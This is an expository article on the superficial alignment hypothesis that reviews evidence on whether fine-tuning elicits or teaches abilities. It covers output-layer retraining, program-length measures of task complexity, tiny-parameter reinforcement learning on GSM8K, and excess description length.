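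In one example from Chen and colleagues, a change of wording led to better arithmetic. The problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at 68 dollars a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at 80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at 55. The base model added the three prices and got 203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out 204, 160 and 330, but added them up to 894. The chat model got the right total, 694. The new opening led the model to a sensible method, but it still got one digit wrong. They attribute that kind of error to a lack of deeper knowledge that the output layer can't supply.

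The LIMA rows fit poorly with the sufficiency claim. Tuning on LIMA recovered only 11% of the 7-billion-parameter chat model's gain in mathematics and 19% of the larger one's, and it left both models slightly more toxic than before. But some of the ability that LIMA failed to bring out was already in the base model, because the new output layer recovered far more of the gain while the layers that process the problem stayed frozen.

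The experiment doesn't test whether a few examples are enough, because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on the chat model's full probabilities at every token, which carry much more information than example answers do. It is also debatable whether the output layer is the right place to separate superficial from deep knowledge. A prompt changes no weights, but it does change the activations in the middle layers. An improvement from a few solved examples in the prompt could therefore count as deep knowledge under this definition, although most people would call it elicitation.

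Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise a related objection, that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract. They add that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. In Llama-2-7B, that layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 dimensions), which occupy about 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. When they retrained the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, they got neither a small update nor a high GSM8K score.

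### Counting the bits

Their own measure is task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model. No procedure can compute this length in general. But any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound, since the shortest one can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore looked for short programs of three kinds:

- prompting programs, which store a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and put them in the prompt;
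- training programs, which store a selection of examples and tune the model on them before it answers;
- adapter programs, which store a small set of extra weights and add them to the model.

The length of a program is the size of its script plus the size of whatever it stores, excluding standard software libraries. The programs use the model to compress stored text, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway therefore take very few bits to store.

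Without adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. If this was a prompting program, its script used 3,704 bits and the stored text only 654, about as much as an 80-character line of plain text. In that case, the result is another strong few-shot score, expressed in bits. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

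This way of counting addresses the argument from rising curves. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the target score part of the claim, because the last few points may need far more information than all the earlier ones. In their own results, a 151-kilobyte program, nearly 300 times as long as the 4,358-bit one, raised Olmo 3 32B's score only from 72.2% to 78.4%, and even their longest programs did not do substantially better. A rising curve is therefore compatible with a model being easy to adapt to 72% and hard to adapt to 90%.

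A control that earlier studies lacked supports the origin claim. The same methods scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K when applied to an Olmo 3 7B with random weights, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. Pretraining was clearly necessary, but this control can't show which part of it mattered, because a model with random weights lacks language ability as well as mathematical ability. A model pretrained on ordinary text with the mathematics removed would be a more informative comparison.

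Other results fit the word "superficial" less well. An earlier version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed programs of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%, while the finished version reached 82.8%. The finished version had seen questions based on GSM8K's training set and had trained on trillions more tokens, so the gap may well include skills that the earlier version didn't have.

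All these tests use exact scoring. For instruction following, Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose IFEval over human raters and judges because they considered it simpler and more reliable. Their definition would also accept a judge's verdict as the score. LIMA would then be a fairly short program for reaching a certain win rate, but that would not bound the length of a program for solving mathematics problems.

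### Small updates from many examples

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, not the data and computing used to find it, so a short program doesn't imply a small dataset. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show how much the two can differ. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, which scale fixed random changes to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning raised its GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%.

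A course in arithmetic can't fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had the ability. But finding those bytes took three passes through GSM8K's full training set of 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem. The result supports the claim that the ability came from pretraining, but it doesn't show whether a thousand examples would have been enough.

This result also needs some discounting because the model had already been instruction-tuned, and Morris and colleagues mention that similar problems may have been in Qwen models' pretraining data. In another experiment in the paper, with different settings, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K without further training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the prompt and the answer format.

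*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that had only been pretrained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of the model's total.

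### Could any result refute it?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that their version of the hypothesis, in which a pretrained model lets a short program perform many complex tasks, is informal. It sets no threshold for program length or score and doesn't specify how many tasks count as "many". They also can't estimate how long a program would need to be without the model, so they can't measure how much the model contributes.

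These upper bounds can show that a task is easy to reach but not that it is hard, because a shorter program than the best one found may exist. Lower bounds are possible only in special cases. Suppose someone assigns random ten-digit telephone numbers to 1,000 people after a model's pretraining has ended. The numbers contain about 33,200 bits, so a program that reproduces nearly all of them can't be much shorter than that, whatever model it uses. But this is a single, artificial task, so a defender of the hypothesis could easily accept the result.

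No result could refute the restated hypothesis as it stands. Researchers could make it testable by choosing the tasks, target scores and maximum program length before running the experiments, although a failure would still mean only that nobody had found a short enough program. The original sufficiency claim is easier to test because it concerns training examples rather than programs. Researchers would need to set a target score, such as 90% of what the fully tuned model achieves, and check whether a model tuned on a thousand examples reaches it on most of the tasks.

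For the origin claim, the most useful measurement may be the one that Donoway and colleagues propose. Excess description length, or EDL, estimates how much generally useful information a model absorbs from its training data:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

Suppose a model uses 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits to encode four examples in turn as it trains, and the finished model uses 2 bits for each new example. The four examples took 18 bits in total, and the finished model would use 8 bits for four new ones, so the EDL is 10 bits. If the labels are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new examples, and the EDL is about zero.

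Donoway and colleagues predict that when tuning elicits an ability, the EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the model soon has all the information it needs. When tuning teaches an ability, the EDL per example may rise for a while before it falls. They also preview an experiment in which first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

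The measure depends on the training method and so far covers only supervised tuning. Learning the answer format also produces a burst of EDL at the start, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer's own tokens. Otherwise, a dataset that mainly teaches format could be mistaken for one that teaches a skill.

As a second check, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring how often repeated sampling from the base model produces a complete solution before any tuning, and whether the model can carry out each step when someone else has broken the problem up. If it can do both, tuning probably just makes success more frequent, but if it can do neither, some of the ability may have to come from tuning.

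Qu studied a case in between, training three small models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some could perform every operation reliably, yet reinforcement learning didn't improve them because they never produced a complete solution that it could reward. After supervised training on a modest number of examples of the combination, reinforcement learning improved them substantially. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether learning to combine existing operations is a new capability or a new use of old ones, and researchers would have to decide that before they could count the result for or against the origin claim.
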